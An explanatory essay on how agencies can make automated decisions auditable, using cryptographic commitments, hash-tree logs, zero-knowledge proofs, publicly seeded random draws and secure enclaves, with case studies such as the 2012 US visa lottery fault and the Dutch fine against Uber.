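The agency cannot substitute another formula, because it would need a second file with the same hash. The best known general attack on SHA-256 needs about 2^128 attempts to find two files with matching hashes, far more than any computer could make.

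The random value *r* keeps the file secret. Suppose the agency committed to a claim form with thirty yes-or-no answers and left out *r*. A neighbour could hash all billion or so possible forms on a home computer and see which one matched. With *r* included, the neighbour would also have to guess 32 random bytes. The agency must look after *r* as carefully as the file, because without it nobody can check the file against the gazette.

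Whether a reviewer can rely on the commitment depends on how the agency publishes it. If *c* is stored only in the agency's archive, an official who replaces the formula can replace *c* as well. The agency could also publish ten commitments to ten different formulas in January and open whichever suits it in November. A regulator can prevent this by allowing only one numbered commitment for each policy and period. If the agency might refuse to open the commitment, the regulator can demand a sealed copy of *r* and *m* in January.

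A commitment shows that the formula existed by January but not that the agency used it. To show that it used the formula, the agency needs further tools, such as zero-knowledge proofs.

### From one file to 100,000 records

A gazette has no room for a separate commitment to each of 100,000 decision records. The agency can use a *hash tree* to reduce what it has to publish to 32 bytes.

Suppose the agency has only eight records. It computes a commitment to each, *h*₁ to *h*₈. It then joins neighbouring commitments in pairs and hashes each pair to get *h*₁₂, *h*₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈. It pairs and hashes these again to get *h*₁₂₃₄ and *h*₅₆₇₈, and hashes those two together to get a single value called the root. The agency publishes the root, which would change if even one letter in any record changed.

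The claimant with record 3 can now check that the published root covers her record. The agency gives her the record, its random value and three hashes: *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈. She computes *h*₃ from the record and its random value, then combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, that with *h*₁₂ to get *h*₁₂₃₄, and that with *h*₅₆₇₈ to get a root. If it matches the root in the gazette, her record was in the tree when the agency published the root. In practice an app would do the arithmetic.

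Eight records need three levels of pairing because 2³ = 8. Sixteen levels are enough for only 65,536 records, so the agency's 100,000 records need 17, which are enough for 131,072. The claimant receives 17 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 544 bytes, which would fit in a square barcode on her decision letter. The hashes reveal nothing about other claimants, because every record has its own random value. If the number of claims doubled, she would need one more hash.

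The agency makes decisions all year, so it adds new records to the tree and publishes a new root every evening. This makes the record an append-only log, meaning that the agency can add entries but cannot remove or alter any without detection. A reviewer who has Monday's and Tuesday's roots can ask for a list of hashes, at most 18 for a log of this size, and compute both roots from it. This proves that Tuesday's log begins with all of Monday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. The public logs of website security certificates, known as Certificate Transparency, work this way.

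Staff can still edit a record until the evening of the day they create it, so a reviewer has to trust the agency about the time stamps within each day. And the method detects changes only if someone outside the agency keeps the old roots and compares them.

Running such a log takes very little computing time. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (Kao, 2025) describes one that Codebat Technologies built for AI in hospitals, drug development and finance. Each record holds a digital signature and eight hashes, which cover the model, code, input, output and policy in force, among other things. One processor core produced about 35,000 records a second, so the agency's 100,000 claims would take about three seconds. The hashes are useful only if the operator also keeps the files behind them. The record has no field for human actions, although an approval can have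 its own record.

Kao defines the log's security through games that an attacker should have almost no chance of winning. In one, the attacker tries to produce a valid record of an event that the system never processed. In another, the attacker tries to produce two conflicting logs with the same short summary, such as a root. An operator could evade the second guarantee by giving the regulator one root and the claimant another. Publishing the root in the gazette prevents this, because everyone reads the same one. Hashes cannot prevent an operator from feeding false facts into a system that works correctly.

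### False inputs, missing cases and invented ones

South Africa's grant agency relied on databases that both sides in the lawsuit agreed were out of date when it refused people grants. An append-only log would have preserved the outdated entries but not corrected them.

To catch false inputs, the benefits agency can send each claimant a list of the facts it used, with their sources, and let her correct them. An auditor can also draw 400 records at random and compare them with original documents from banks and employers. If all 400 match, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.75 per cent of all records contain an error that the documents would reveal.

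A log can also be incomplete. Suppose the agency wrongly refuses a batch of claims and never logs them. The remaining entries are all genuine and every root is consistent, so checking them doesn't reveal the omission. To guard against this, the agency can give each claimant a signed receipt containing a serial number and a commitment to her claim when she applies. She can later check that the log contains her record. If it doesn't, the receipt proves that the agency accepted her claim and left it out.

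Few people will check, but a small number is enough. Suppose one claimant in 100 checks and the agency cannot tell who will. If it leaves out 50 claims, the chance that at least one of those claimants checks is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 per cent. If it leaves out 500, the chance is over 99 per cent. However, the agency may be able to guess that people without internet access will not check. A charity or ombudsman could collect receipts from these claimants and check on their behalf.

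If an official pays a friend's claim by hand so that it skips the scoring and the draw, receipts will not expose the missing case, because the friend will not complain. An auditor can find the payment by comparing the log with the treasury's list of payments, since every payment should have a log entry.

The agency could also add claims that nobody made. Suppose it has too few inspectors and mixes 10,000 invented claims into the random draw. On average, about 37 of the 400 selected claims will be invented and need no inspector. A real claimant's chance of selection falls from 1 in 246 to 1 in 271. Invented claims can also make the agency's error rate look better. If it made 3,000 mistakes in 100,000 real cases, adding 10,000 invented cases without mistakes would lower its reported error rate from 3 per cent to 2.7 per cent.

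An auditor can check for invented claimants by looking up a random sample in the population register. If 10,000 of 110,000 claimants were invented, a sample of 50 would have a less than 1 per cent chance of missing them all. The register and the payment list are useful only if someone other than the operator of the benefits system keeps them. If one ministry runs both the benefits system and the payments, the same official may be able to alter both. The auditor also learns from the matching who receives benefits, and so needs a duty of confidentiality.

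### Software that writes the reasons

An unaltered record can still mislead a reviewer if the software restricted what officials could write in it. The US Social Security Administration requires the examiners who first decide disability claims to use its Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT. The tool guides examiners through a five-step evaluation, screen by screen, and produces a standard explanation from their answers. This explanation becomes the agency's official account of the decision and an important part of the record that administrative judges and federal courts review.

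Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that a tool of this kind can change the law in practice. With version 9.0 of eCAT, the agency stopped examiners from using Rule 204.00, one of its medical-vocational rules, to direct a decision, but it did not amend the regulation. If software removes a permissible line of reasoning, that reasoning also disappears from the explanation, so a judge cannot tell whether the examiner rejected it or never had the option.

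The eCAT example supports the argument only weakly. In its notice, the agency referred to preventing examiners from using the rule "inadvertently", so the change may just have stopped a common mistake, and Talbert does not identify anyone who lost a benefit because of it. Talbert's other example is clearer. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement changed its risk assessment software so that it could no longer recommend release, and one study estimated that this cut releases by half.

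Talbert wants agencies to disclose the design features that limit how officials can reason, and to consider public consultation when a change affects outcomes. The benefits agency can also improve its records by publishing a commitment to every version of its screens and menus and storing the version number with each decision. A court could then reconstruct which options the officer had in March. Each screen should have a free-text box where the officer can give a reason that the menus do not include. If hundreds of officers type the same reason, the agency and its reviewers will know that the software is too narrow.

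### Evidence that a person took part

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Official guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). An operator therefore needs evidence of what its staff did. Two cases against Uber show what happens when that evidence is missing or weak.

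In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. Software suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low passenger ratings, and persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. Uber also told drivers too little about the process, according to the summary in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine. The French regulator, CNIL, received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

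Uber disputes part of this account. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. With so few cases, a reliable record of who reviewed each one, and when, could quickly settle this part of the dispute.

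In an earlier case, Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that a risk team in Kraków had investigated each suspected fraud by hand before the company deactivated the drivers. In April 2023 the court found that Uber had not shown these checks to be much more than symbolic, according to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*. Uber could give no examples or numbers of drivers the team had spoken to before making a final decision.

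A name and a ticked box would probably not have satisfied that court. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that, under the Dutch authority's 2025 draft guidance, human assessors need real authority to overrule the software and must use it when warranted. The benefits agency can record how long each officer had the file open, which documents they read, and how often they departed from the score. An officer who approved 240 payment stops in an eight-hour day spent an average of two minutes on each, too little time to read six months of bank statements.

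These figures can mislead. An officer can leave a file open during lunch, and an officer who seldom overrules a good score may be doing the job well. A better test is to plant cases with an obvious mistake, such as a bank account that belongs to someone else, and count how many the officer catches. The log must label the planted cases as tests, with the label hidden from the officer, or they will look like invented claims.

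The score itself may need the same scrutiny. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Rijo explains. Article 22 may therefore still apply to an agency whose officer signs each decision but always follows the score. It allows automated decisions that a national law authorises, though, and many benefits agencies would rely on such a law.

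### Lost keys and records that must last

Cryptographic evidence depends on secrets that people must keep safe, and even experts lose them. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the professional body for cryptographers, held its 2025 election with a system that encrypts every ballot. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and all three parts were needed to count the votes. In November 2025, the association announced that one trustee had irretrievably lost their part. Nobody could decrypt the result, so the association reran the election and changed the rule to require any two of the three parts.

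If each trustee has a 5 per cent chance of losing their part and the losses are independent, a count that needs all three parts fails about 14 per cent of the time. The new rule, which requires any two parts, reduces this to about 0.7 per cent. However, it also lets two dishonest trustees read the ballots without the third, so the trustees should come from organisations with different interests.

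The benefits agency could divide the key to its encrypted case files among itself, the regulator and a court. It should back up the random values for its commitments in the same way. Losing the key that signs receipts is less serious, because the agency can announce a new one. But a thief with that key could sign false receipts. Kao's proofs do not cover this because they assume the signing key is safe inside protected hardware.

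Evidence may also have to outlast the methods that protect it. Hospitals, banks and drug companies often keep audit logs for ten years or longer. Large quantum computers could break the digital signatures in common use today. Kao describes an attack called "harvest now, forge later", in which an attacker copies a log today, waits for a suitable machine, and then forges records that appear to come from 2026. An operator could also disown a genuine but embarrassing record by claiming that anyone could have forged it.

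Kao compares three defences. An operator can sign new records with both an ordinary and a quantum-resistant signature. It can add quantum-resistant signatures to old records, but it must do so before anyone can forge the old signatures, or it may be signing forgeries. Or it can gather old records into a hash tree and preserve the root.

The last defence suits the benefits agency, because known quantum attacks weaken hash functions much less than they weaken ordinary signatures. Ten years of nightly roots come to about 3,650 hashes, or 117 kilobytes. The agency can combine them in a tree of 12 levels and print the final 32 bytes in a newspaper, so that libraries would hold copies nobody could alter unnoticed. Signing the nightly root instead of every record also saves space. Kao's record layout allows at most 256 bytes for a signature, but the smallest signature in ML-DSA, the main quantum-resistant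 standard in the United States, takes 2,420.

To reproduce a decision from March 2026 in 2036, a reviewer needs the formula, the programs it relied on, and a machine that can run them. A hash does not keep old software running, so the agency should rerun a sample of old decisions every year, while the people who know how to repair the software are still around.

Privacy law requires the agency to delete personal data that it no longer needs. An append-only log can still comply if it contains only commitments. Once the agency deletes the claimant's file and its random value, the 32 bytes left in the log reveal nothing about her. Everyone else can still verify their records, because the hashes in the tree have not changed. An agency could abuse this by destroying awkward files and citing privacy, so it should publish its deletion dates in advance, set them later than the last date for an appeal,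 and log every deletion.

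## Proving that the same rule was applied to every case

The benefits agency could commit to an acceptable formula in January, score its 100,000 claims with a different one, and keep accurate records of the results. An auditor could detect this by obtaining the committed formula and rerunning every claim. But the auditor would then see everyone's bank details, and the public would have to trust the auditor's findings. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the agency can show anyone that the formula it committed to produced the decisions it recorded, without revealing the formula or the claims.

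### How a zero-knowledge proof works

The *prover* knows some hidden data, and the *verifier* wants to be sure that a statement about the data is true. Suppose a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look identical to her, and the prover tells her that one is red and the other green. She hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks him whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, he can always answer correctly. If they are the same, he has to guess, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. She becomes convinced that the colours differ, but she still doesn't know which ball is red. His answers give her no other information, because she already knew each time whether she had swapped the balls.

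The method requires one party, the prover, to know all the hidden data. The benefits agency qualifies because it knows both its formula and the claims. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a sales contractor who proves that she paid enough tax without revealing her prices. In their other example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, but neither knows both fortunes. That problem calls for multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data.

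Proofs about computer programs also depend on a random question, but the agency first has to rewrite its program as arithmetic. Suppose the secret formula multiplies the number of missing payslips, *m*, by a weight *w*₁, and the number of recent address changes, *a*, by a weight *w*₂. It adds the two results and picks the claim if the total reaches a cut-off *t*. As equations, this becomes:

1. *p* = *w*₁ × *m*
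2. *q* = *w*₂ × *a*
3. *d* = *p* + *q* − *t*
4. *d* = *b*₀ + 2*b*₁ + 4*b*₂ + … + 128*b*₇
5. *b* × (*b* − 1) = 0, for each of the eight *b*'s

Equation 5 forces every *b* to be 0 or 1. Equation 4 can then hold only if *d* lies between 0 and 255, so the score must have reached the cut-off. For example, with weights of 4 and 3 and a cut-off of 20, a claimant with two missing payslips and five address changes scores 23. Her *d* is 3, and the agency can satisfy the equations by setting *b*₀ and *b*₁ to 1 and the rest to 0. If her score were 18, *d* would be −2, and no choice of zeros and ones would work. The full program has matching equations for claims below the cut-off, so the proof looks the same either way.

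A realistic formula might need a million multiplications, and the verifier can check them all at once. The agency numbers them from 1 to *n* and constructs three polynomials, *L*, *R* and *O*, such that *L*(*i*) and *R*(*i*) are the two factors in multiplication *i* and *O*(*i*) is the product. Every multiplication is correct exactly when some polynomial *H* satisfies

*L*(*x*) · *R*(*x*) − *O*(*x*) = *H*(*x*) · (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)…(*x* − *n*).

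At *x* = 1, 2, …, *n* the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side must be zero there too. The verifier tests this equation at a single random point. If the agency cheated on even one multiplication, the two sides are different polynomials that agree at fewer than 2*n* points. The numbers wrap around at a 77-digit prime, so the verifier has vastly more points to choose from. With a million multiplications, the chance that a false proof passes is below one in 10^70. A similar test covers the additions and confirms that each equation uses the numbers from the earlier ones.

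The agency has to commit to its polynomials before it learns the point, or it could invent some that agree only there. It also mixes random numbers into them so that their values at that point reveal nothing about the claim. The agency can derive the point from a hash of its own commitments, so no live verifier has to choose it, and the agency can publish the proof for anyone to check. Cryptographers call short proofs of this kind SNARKs, for "succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge". Some SNARKs take the point from a one-time setup instead. Anyone who keeps the secret numbers from that setup can forge proofs, so the agency should not run the setup alone.

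The verifier sees the equations but not the numbers in them, so she learns that the rule is a weighted sum with a cut-off. If even that is sensitive, the equations can instead describe a small general-purpose computer that reads the formula as data, though such a proof takes more work.

### Three commitments for every decision

Kroll and colleagues connect the proof to three commitments: *A* to the decision policy, *B* to the inputs of one case, and *C* to the outcome of that case. The operator proves that the policy inside *A*, applied to the inputs inside *B*, gives the outcome inside *C*. The benefits agency would proceed as follows:

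1. In January it publishes *A*, which covers the formula and the cut-off.
2. For each claim, it computes *B* from the claimant's file and *C* from the decision.
3. It generates the proof and adds *B*, *C* and the proof to its public log.
4. It gives the claimant the random values that open her own *B* and *C*, but not *A*.

The claimant can now check that the agency had her facts right and recorded the decision it told her about. The agency can commit to her whole file, including facts the formula doesn't use, to avoid hinting at which facts raise the score. A newspaper or campaign group that knows none of the facts can still download the log and run the checking program on all 100,000 proofs.

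Every proof refers to the same *A*. If the agency had scored claim 57,312 with another formula and got a different outcome, it could not produce a valid proof for that claim against the January commitment. It would have to publish a second policy commitment, which everyone would see. A commitment alone does not prevent an agency from sealing a meaningless file in January, but the agency could not prove anything with that file.

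If the claimant sues, the court can order the agency to open *A*, *B* and *C*. An expert then checks the three files against the published commitments and reruns the claim. Under American procedure, a judge may presume that evidence a party deliberately destroyed was unfavourable to that party, and Kroll and colleagues suggest applying the same presumption when an operator cannot or will not open a commitment. Opening *A* in public would reveal the formula used for all 100,000 claimants, so the court would normally want to read it under a confidentiality order.

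A rule that is applied to everyone can still be written to target one person. A formula could add 50 points for a particular combination of postcode, gender and birth month, which Kroll and colleagues warn may be enough to single out an individual. Publishing *A* before the claims arrive is only a partial defence, since officials can often guess what a known claimant will submit. The agency can also prove that the formula has no input for postcode, gender or birth month. To do this, it publishes a second program that checks formulas for those inputs, and proves in zero knowledge that the program finds none when run on the formula inside *A*.

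The same technique can answer some *counterfactual questions*, such as what the system would have decided if a person's gender had been different. Kroll and colleagues suggest having the software compute each decision twice, the second time with the person's gender reversed, and proving that the two results match. The proof covers only the people in the log, so it doesn't show how the system would treat combinations of facts that no claimant has yet presented.

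*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* applies the same tools to government access to encrypted data, where the rules as well as the records may be secret. Its design prevents officials from back-dating records and lets them delete a record in an accountable way. It also provides information-theoretic hiding, meaning that even unlimited computing power would not reveal the contents, which is valuable for proofs that stay on a public log for decades.

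### When a claimant disputes the facts

In the protocol from Kroll's dissertation, only the authority committed to each person's data. If a claimant said she had declared savings of 900 and the authority had entered 9,000, the log would not show who was telling the truth. Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018) report in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* that any subject of a decision could falsely accuse the authority. Kroll had analysed the protocol informally and considered only how to hold the authority to account. Even an honest authority would soon find its proofs worthless if it faced thousands of accusations it could not refute.

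Künnemann and colleagues require a protocol to identify, after any violation, exactly those parties whose misconduct was enough to cause it. They repaired Kroll's protocol in two ways and used software to check both versions against this requirement. In the first version, the claimant makes and signs her own commitment to her data. Before going ahead, the authority confirms that the commitment matches what she sent. Checking this version took about two hours. In the second, the claimant's commitment replaces *B*, so there is only one commitment to keep, and the check took half an hour.

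Anyone can act as judge by applying a fixed procedure to the log and the claimant's complaint. In several situations, however, the records are too damaged to show whether the decision was right, and the procedure requires an "oracle" that supplies the correct answer. A court that can order the agency to reveal its formula could calculate that answer, but a newspaper could not. The authority can also stall by never finishing the process, a problem Künnemann and colleagues leave open. Their result does not cover random draws, because they removed Kroll's method of generating random numbers from their model.

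A claimant's signature protects only the facts she supplies. Much of the data behind a fraud score comes from banks, employers and other government offices. The agency could ask each of them to sign a commitment to the data it sends, so a court could trace a wrong balance to the bank that reported it or the official who changed it.

### A draw that nobody can rig

The random half of the agency's procedure is harder to prove, because an official could repeat the draw until it picked the claimant he wanted checked. In a single draw from the 98,400 remaining claims, her chance of selection is 400/98,400, or about 0.4 per cent. If the official can repeat the draw 1,000 times and keep whichever list he likes, the chance that at least one list includes her is

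1 − (1 − 400/98,400)^1,000 ≈ 0.98.

He would need about 61,000 attempts on average to select two particular people in the same draw, which is still practical for a computer. If the program takes its random numbers from the operating system and doesn't store them, nobody can repeat the draw to check whether the published list was the first one it produced.

The first remedy is to record one number, the *seed*, and compute all the random numbers in a draw from it. The computation uses a cryptographic function, which always gives the same results for the same seed. The agency could hash the seed together with each claim's identifier, sort the claims by hash, and pick the 400 lowest. A reviewer who has the seed and the list of claims can repeat these steps and get the same 400.

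Repeating the draw does not show that it was fair, because the official could try 1,000 seeds and record the one he liked. The seed therefore has to come from a process that nobody controls. Kroll and colleagues recommend combining several ingredients. A simple version for the agency gives each claim the value

*v* = *H*(*K* ‖ *R* ‖ *id*),

where *K* is a secret number that the agency commits to in advance, *R* is a public random value, and *id* identifies the claim. The agency closes the list of claims and publishes commitments to the list and to *K*. Only then does an outside source produce *R*.

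The agency fixed *K* before anyone knew *R*, so it could not choose a *K* that would select a particular claimant. Whoever produces *R* doesn't know *K*, so they can't target anyone either. *K* also stops claimants from working out their own values once *R* is public, which prevents a cheat from learning of an inspection in advance and preparing for it. The identifier ties each value to one claim. Without it, the agency could reorder the claims to assign the values that trigger an inspection to the people it wanted to check. Kroll and colleagues recommend an identifier that the operator cannot change, such as a social security number.

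If the agency and the source of *R* conspire, they can rig the draw. The source could be a lottery machine with numbered balls, dice thrown in public, or the "beacon" of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes random data every few minutes. Somebody can weight the dice, or chill some of the balls and pick out the cold ones. NIST lost some trust after it standardised a random number generator in which the National Security Agency had very likely planted a back door. The 1969 American draft lottery, which drew birthdays from a container, was biased by month even though there was no sign of tampering.

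Several sources are safer than one, because the combined value is unpredictable as long as at least one source is honest and independent. All of them must commit to their numbers before any are revealed, or whoever reveals last could choose a number to get the result they want. Whoever runs a source can still refuse to reveal its number if they dislike the result, and the agency could do the same by pretending to have lost *K*. Each refusal gains only one more draw, so a single refusal raises the chance of catching the unlucky claimant from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent. A regulator can remove this advantage by holding a sealed copy of *K*.

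The agency could publish *K* afterwards so that people could check the draw, but then anyone who knew a claimant's identifier could work out whether the draw had picked her. Kroll's original protocol used a *verifiable random function* instead. With this function, the holder of a secret key can compute a random-looking value for each identifier and prove that the value is correct without revealing the key. The agency can then publish the 400th-lowest value as a cut-off and prove that every claim below it, and no other, went to an inspector.

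This procedure needs a closed list, but the agency receives claims all year. The agency could instead log each day's claims, wait for that evening's public value, and pick every claim whose *v* falls in the lowest 400/98,400 of the possible range. The number of random checks would then vary from year to year, usually by no more than 40 either way, so the agency would need some spare time in its inspectors' schedules.

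### The American visa lottery

The Diversity Visa Lottery offers up to 55,000 immigrant visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. The law requires the State Department to issue them "strictly in a random order". The federal appeals court decision in *Smirnov v. Clinton* (D.C. Cir. 2012) describes the procedure. The department numbers the entries for each region of the world roughly as they arrive, a computer puts each region's entries into random order, and the department selects winners from the top. It selects more winners than there are visas because many drop out or are ineligible. For the 2012 lottery, it selected 100,000 winners from almost 15 million entries.

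The department posted the results on 1 May 2011. Within days, people complained that nearly all the winners had applied on 5 or 6 October 2010, the first two days of a 30-day entry period. On 13 May the department declared the draw invalid, although about 22,000 people had already seen that they had won. The new program had taken entries in the order the computer stored them instead of randomising them, and 98 per cent of the winners came from the first two days. The other 2 per cent won only because the system had put their later entries into gaps left on the hard drives.

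The department had replaced a commercial statistics program that had worked for years. According to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011), the contractor who wrote the new program tested only whether each region had the right limit and whether the total number of winners was correct, and a broken randomiser passes both tests. The same contractor developed, tested and ran the new program, while the contractor responsible for the old program was still preparing to use the old one. A simple count of winners by entry date would have exposed the fault. If entries had arrived evenly over the 30 days, about 7 per cent of the winners should have come from the first two days.

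Some of the disappointed winners sued to keep their places, arguing that the department's account could not explain why certain entries from 6 October had won. The D.C. Circuit called their argument "little more than guesswork" and upheld the second draw, relying on two sworn declarations by the former head of the office that ran the software. The court's conclusion was probably right, but the plaintiffs could not test whether the department had cancelled the first draw because it was faulty or because it disliked the winners. With a recorded seed and a committed program, the department could have rerun that draw in front of an expert and shown that the seed had no effect on the order.

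Kroll and colleagues use the lottery to show how their tools fit together. Applicants do not want others to know that they applied, so the department cannot publish everything. If it published only anonymous entry numbers, it could assign a winning number to a favoured person afterwards. In their redesign, the department publishes a commitment to its source code in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, long before the draw. It also commits to the data in every application. The seed combines a number drawn at a public ceremony or supplied by independent organisations, a number the department chooses and publishes before the ceremony and before anyone applies, and a hash of each application. The department then proves in zero knowledge that the committed program, run on the committed applications, produces the announced winners.

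The redesign would benefit winners as well as losers. Some governments suspect that the United States selects its friends as winners, and winners have been at risk of reprisals as presumed collaborators. With the redesign, a winner could show proof that she was chosen by chance.

Invented entries remain an unsolved problem, which Kroll and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The department could add entries that belong to nobody and give any winning place to a person of its choice. If it had added 15,000 to the 15 million entries for 2012, about 100 would have won. A real applicant's chance would have fallen by a tenth of one per cent, too little for anyone to notice. The proof would still be valid, because the program would apply the same rule to the invented entries as to all the others. Kroll and colleagues point to research on secure voting for possible solutions.

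The benefits agency can compare its claimants with a population register, but no register covers applicants from most of the world. Commitments help somewhat, because they fix the name and photograph in each entry before the draw. An auditor can then open the winning entries and check that those people, and no others, received the visas. To rig the draw, the department would have to decide in advance whom to favour and enter that person hundreds of times. A rule that took effect in April 2026 could make this easier to detect, since it requires most entrants to supply passport details. The department adopted the rule to stop fraud by outsiders and said it had found about 2.5 million fraudulent entries for 2025 alone, according to the National Law Review's *State Department Final Rule Reinstates Passport Requirement for Diversity Visa Lottery Entries* (2026). If the committed data included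 passport numbers, the department could prove in zero knowledge that no two entries share a number. It could still invent numbers, and only the governments that issue passports could tell which are real.

Nobody has been able to use the new rule yet. The department put off registration for the 2027 lottery in November 2025 and has never opened it. On 14 October 2026 a federal judge ordered the department to open registration by 1 November, but an appeals court suspended the order on 29 October. Registration was still closed on 2 November, according to the National Law Review's *2027 Diversity Visa Lottery Remains on Hold After Ninth Circuit Stay* (2026). Rahman's *Green Card Update* (2026) reports that the appeals court thought the plaintiff, a law firm, had no right to bring the claim, but wrote that it did "not endorse" the failure to open registration. People already selected for 2026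 are also back in court. They say the department has not sent interview notices despite an order to resume processing, and Pulse Ghana's *DV-2026 lottery applicants take US State department back to court* (2026) gives a hearing date of 21 January 2027.

Congress has not repealed the visa lottery. El Cronista's *Federal law still sets 55,000 visa lottery green cards a year* (2026) explains that the statute sets the number of visas but lets the secretary of state decide when people can enter it. Being able to prove that a draw was fair doesn't help applicants if the operator never holds the draw.

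The redesign has remained a proposal. According to Legit.ng's *Green Card Lottery 2026*, the department's guidance says that a computer picks at random from all the entries in each region and that every entry has an equal chance. The department made a similar promise before the 2012 draw. Legit.ng's description mentions no seed, commitment or proof that an applicant could check. No other agency appears to have adopted commitments, a public seed and zero-knowledge proofs together for decisions about individuals.

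### Verified software and the wrong rule

While a zero-knowledge proof covers one run of a program on one set of inputs, *software verification* uses logic to prove that the program has some property whatever data it receives, which removes the need to test for that property. Programmers can add logical statements to existing code and prove them, or write the program in a tool that builds the proof along with the code. They can also check every possible input if there are few enough. Verification is still expensive work for specialists, but Kroll and colleagues note that Airbus has used it for flight software and that researchers have verified the core of an entire operating system.

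Verification proves only that the program matches its specification. Suppose the State Department had required its 2011 program to produce a list in which every entry appears exactly once. The broken program would have passed, because a list in its original order meets that requirement. The specification also needed to require that, with a random seed, every order be equally likely. A zero-knowledge proof would not have revealed the fault either, because the department had applied the same program to all 15 million entries and could have proved that it did.

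Neither kind of proof can establish that a rule is lawful or sensible, which was the main dispute in the South African grant case. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a cryptographic audit trail but acknowledges that it cannot ensure equal treatment or competent human oversight. Nor does a proof correct false inputs. If a bank reports the wrong balance, the agency can still prove that it applied the right formula to that balance.

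Someone therefore has to read the formula and compare it with the law. A regulator or a court-appointed expert can do this in confidence before the first decision and sign a certificate that names the commitment *A*. The commitment matters because operators change software after approval. In many American jurisdictions, officials have replaced certified voting software with newer, uncertified versions to add functions or fix bugs. If the benefits agency did that in March, its proofs would no longer match the *A* on the certificate, and anyone checking the log would see which claim was the first affected.

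## Choosing between proofs, secure hardware, sampling and a trusted examiner

With a zero-knowledge proof, strangers can check the benefits agency's decisions without trusting its staff. Reviewers who are willing to trust somebody often don't need such a proof. Suppose the agency has published the commitment *A* to its scoring formula and claims that this formula produced all 100,000 decisions in its log. It could support the claim with a proof for every decision or with checks on a random sample. It could also run the formula in a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a processor that can attest which program it ran, or show everything in confidence to an examiner.

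### An examiner who sees everything

The agency gives the examiner the formula, the claims and the random values that open the commitments. The examiner confirms that the files match the commitments, reruns the formula on every claim and compares the results with the log. This takes very little computing, so nearly all of the expense is the examiner's time. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) timed a scoring model with 110 parameters on an Apple workstation. Each case took 4.7 millionths of a second. At that speed, the examiner could rescore 100,000 claims in about half a second.

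An examiner can also follow up on things that nobody thought to specify, whereas a proof covers only the statement written down beforehand. If the formula gives a surprising weight to recent address changes, for example, the examiner can ask the agency why and look at the claimants it affects.

The weakness of using a trusted examiner is that everyone else has to take the examiner's word. An examiner may be careless, hope for the agency's next contract, or lose a laptop holding 100,000 people's bank details. These risks are smaller if the regulator chooses and pays the examiner and the data stay in the agency's building. The examiner's report should name *A* and the root of the log, so that a court that doubts the findings can have a second examiner repeat the work on exactly the same files.

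### How an enclave attests to a program

The agency can avoid showing the files to anyone by scoring the claims inside an enclave, which produces a signed statement, or *attestation*, about the program it is running:

1. The agency publishes a list of approved hashes, which covers the scoring program and the sealed formula.
2. It starts the enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so that even the computer's operating system cannot read it, and hashes everything it loads. The resulting hash is the *measurement*.
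3. The enclave creates a signing key of its own, and the regulator sends it a fresh random number.
4. The processor signs the measurement, the random number and the public half of the enclave's key. For this it uses a secret key that belongs to the chip and that the manufacturer vouches for.
5. The regulator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, the measurement against the approved list, and the random number against the one it sent. The random number stops the agency from reusing last year's attestation.
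6. The enclave scores the claims and signs each decision together with a hash of the claim.

The regulator no longer has to trust the agency's staff or the rest of its software, but it does have to trust the chip maker. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one company's enclaves, adds that users must also trust whoever houses the machine. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an attack called TEE.fail that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to tap the connection between processor and memory and extract signing keys. An agency that wanted to cheat could do this in its own server room and then forge attestations, so *Attestable Audit* recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud company, with no interest in the result. The agency should also log each attestation on the day it receives it, so that someone who later steals a key cannot backdate a forged attestation in the log.

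A measurement identifies a program but doesn't describe what it does, so an enclave could have correctly attested to the program that spoiled the 2012 visa lottery. Somebody still has to read the source code, compile it and confirm that the result has the approved hash. For secret source code, *Attestable Audit* proposes that enclaves build and inspect the program and certify that it has an agreed property, in which case the reviewer needs to understand the inspecting program instead.

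An enclave also doesn't ensure that its inputs are true. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that trusted computing can guarantee that a program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is right.

Enclaves are most useful when each side needs to keep something secret from the other. A regulator may want to test the agency's model on invented claims that the agency hasn't seen and can't prepare for, while the agency wants to keep the model secret. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for this situation. Both sides check the enclave's attestation, then send the enclave their encrypted files. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score with hashes of the model, the test program and the test data. When people use the model later, another attestation links each answer to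 the tested model.

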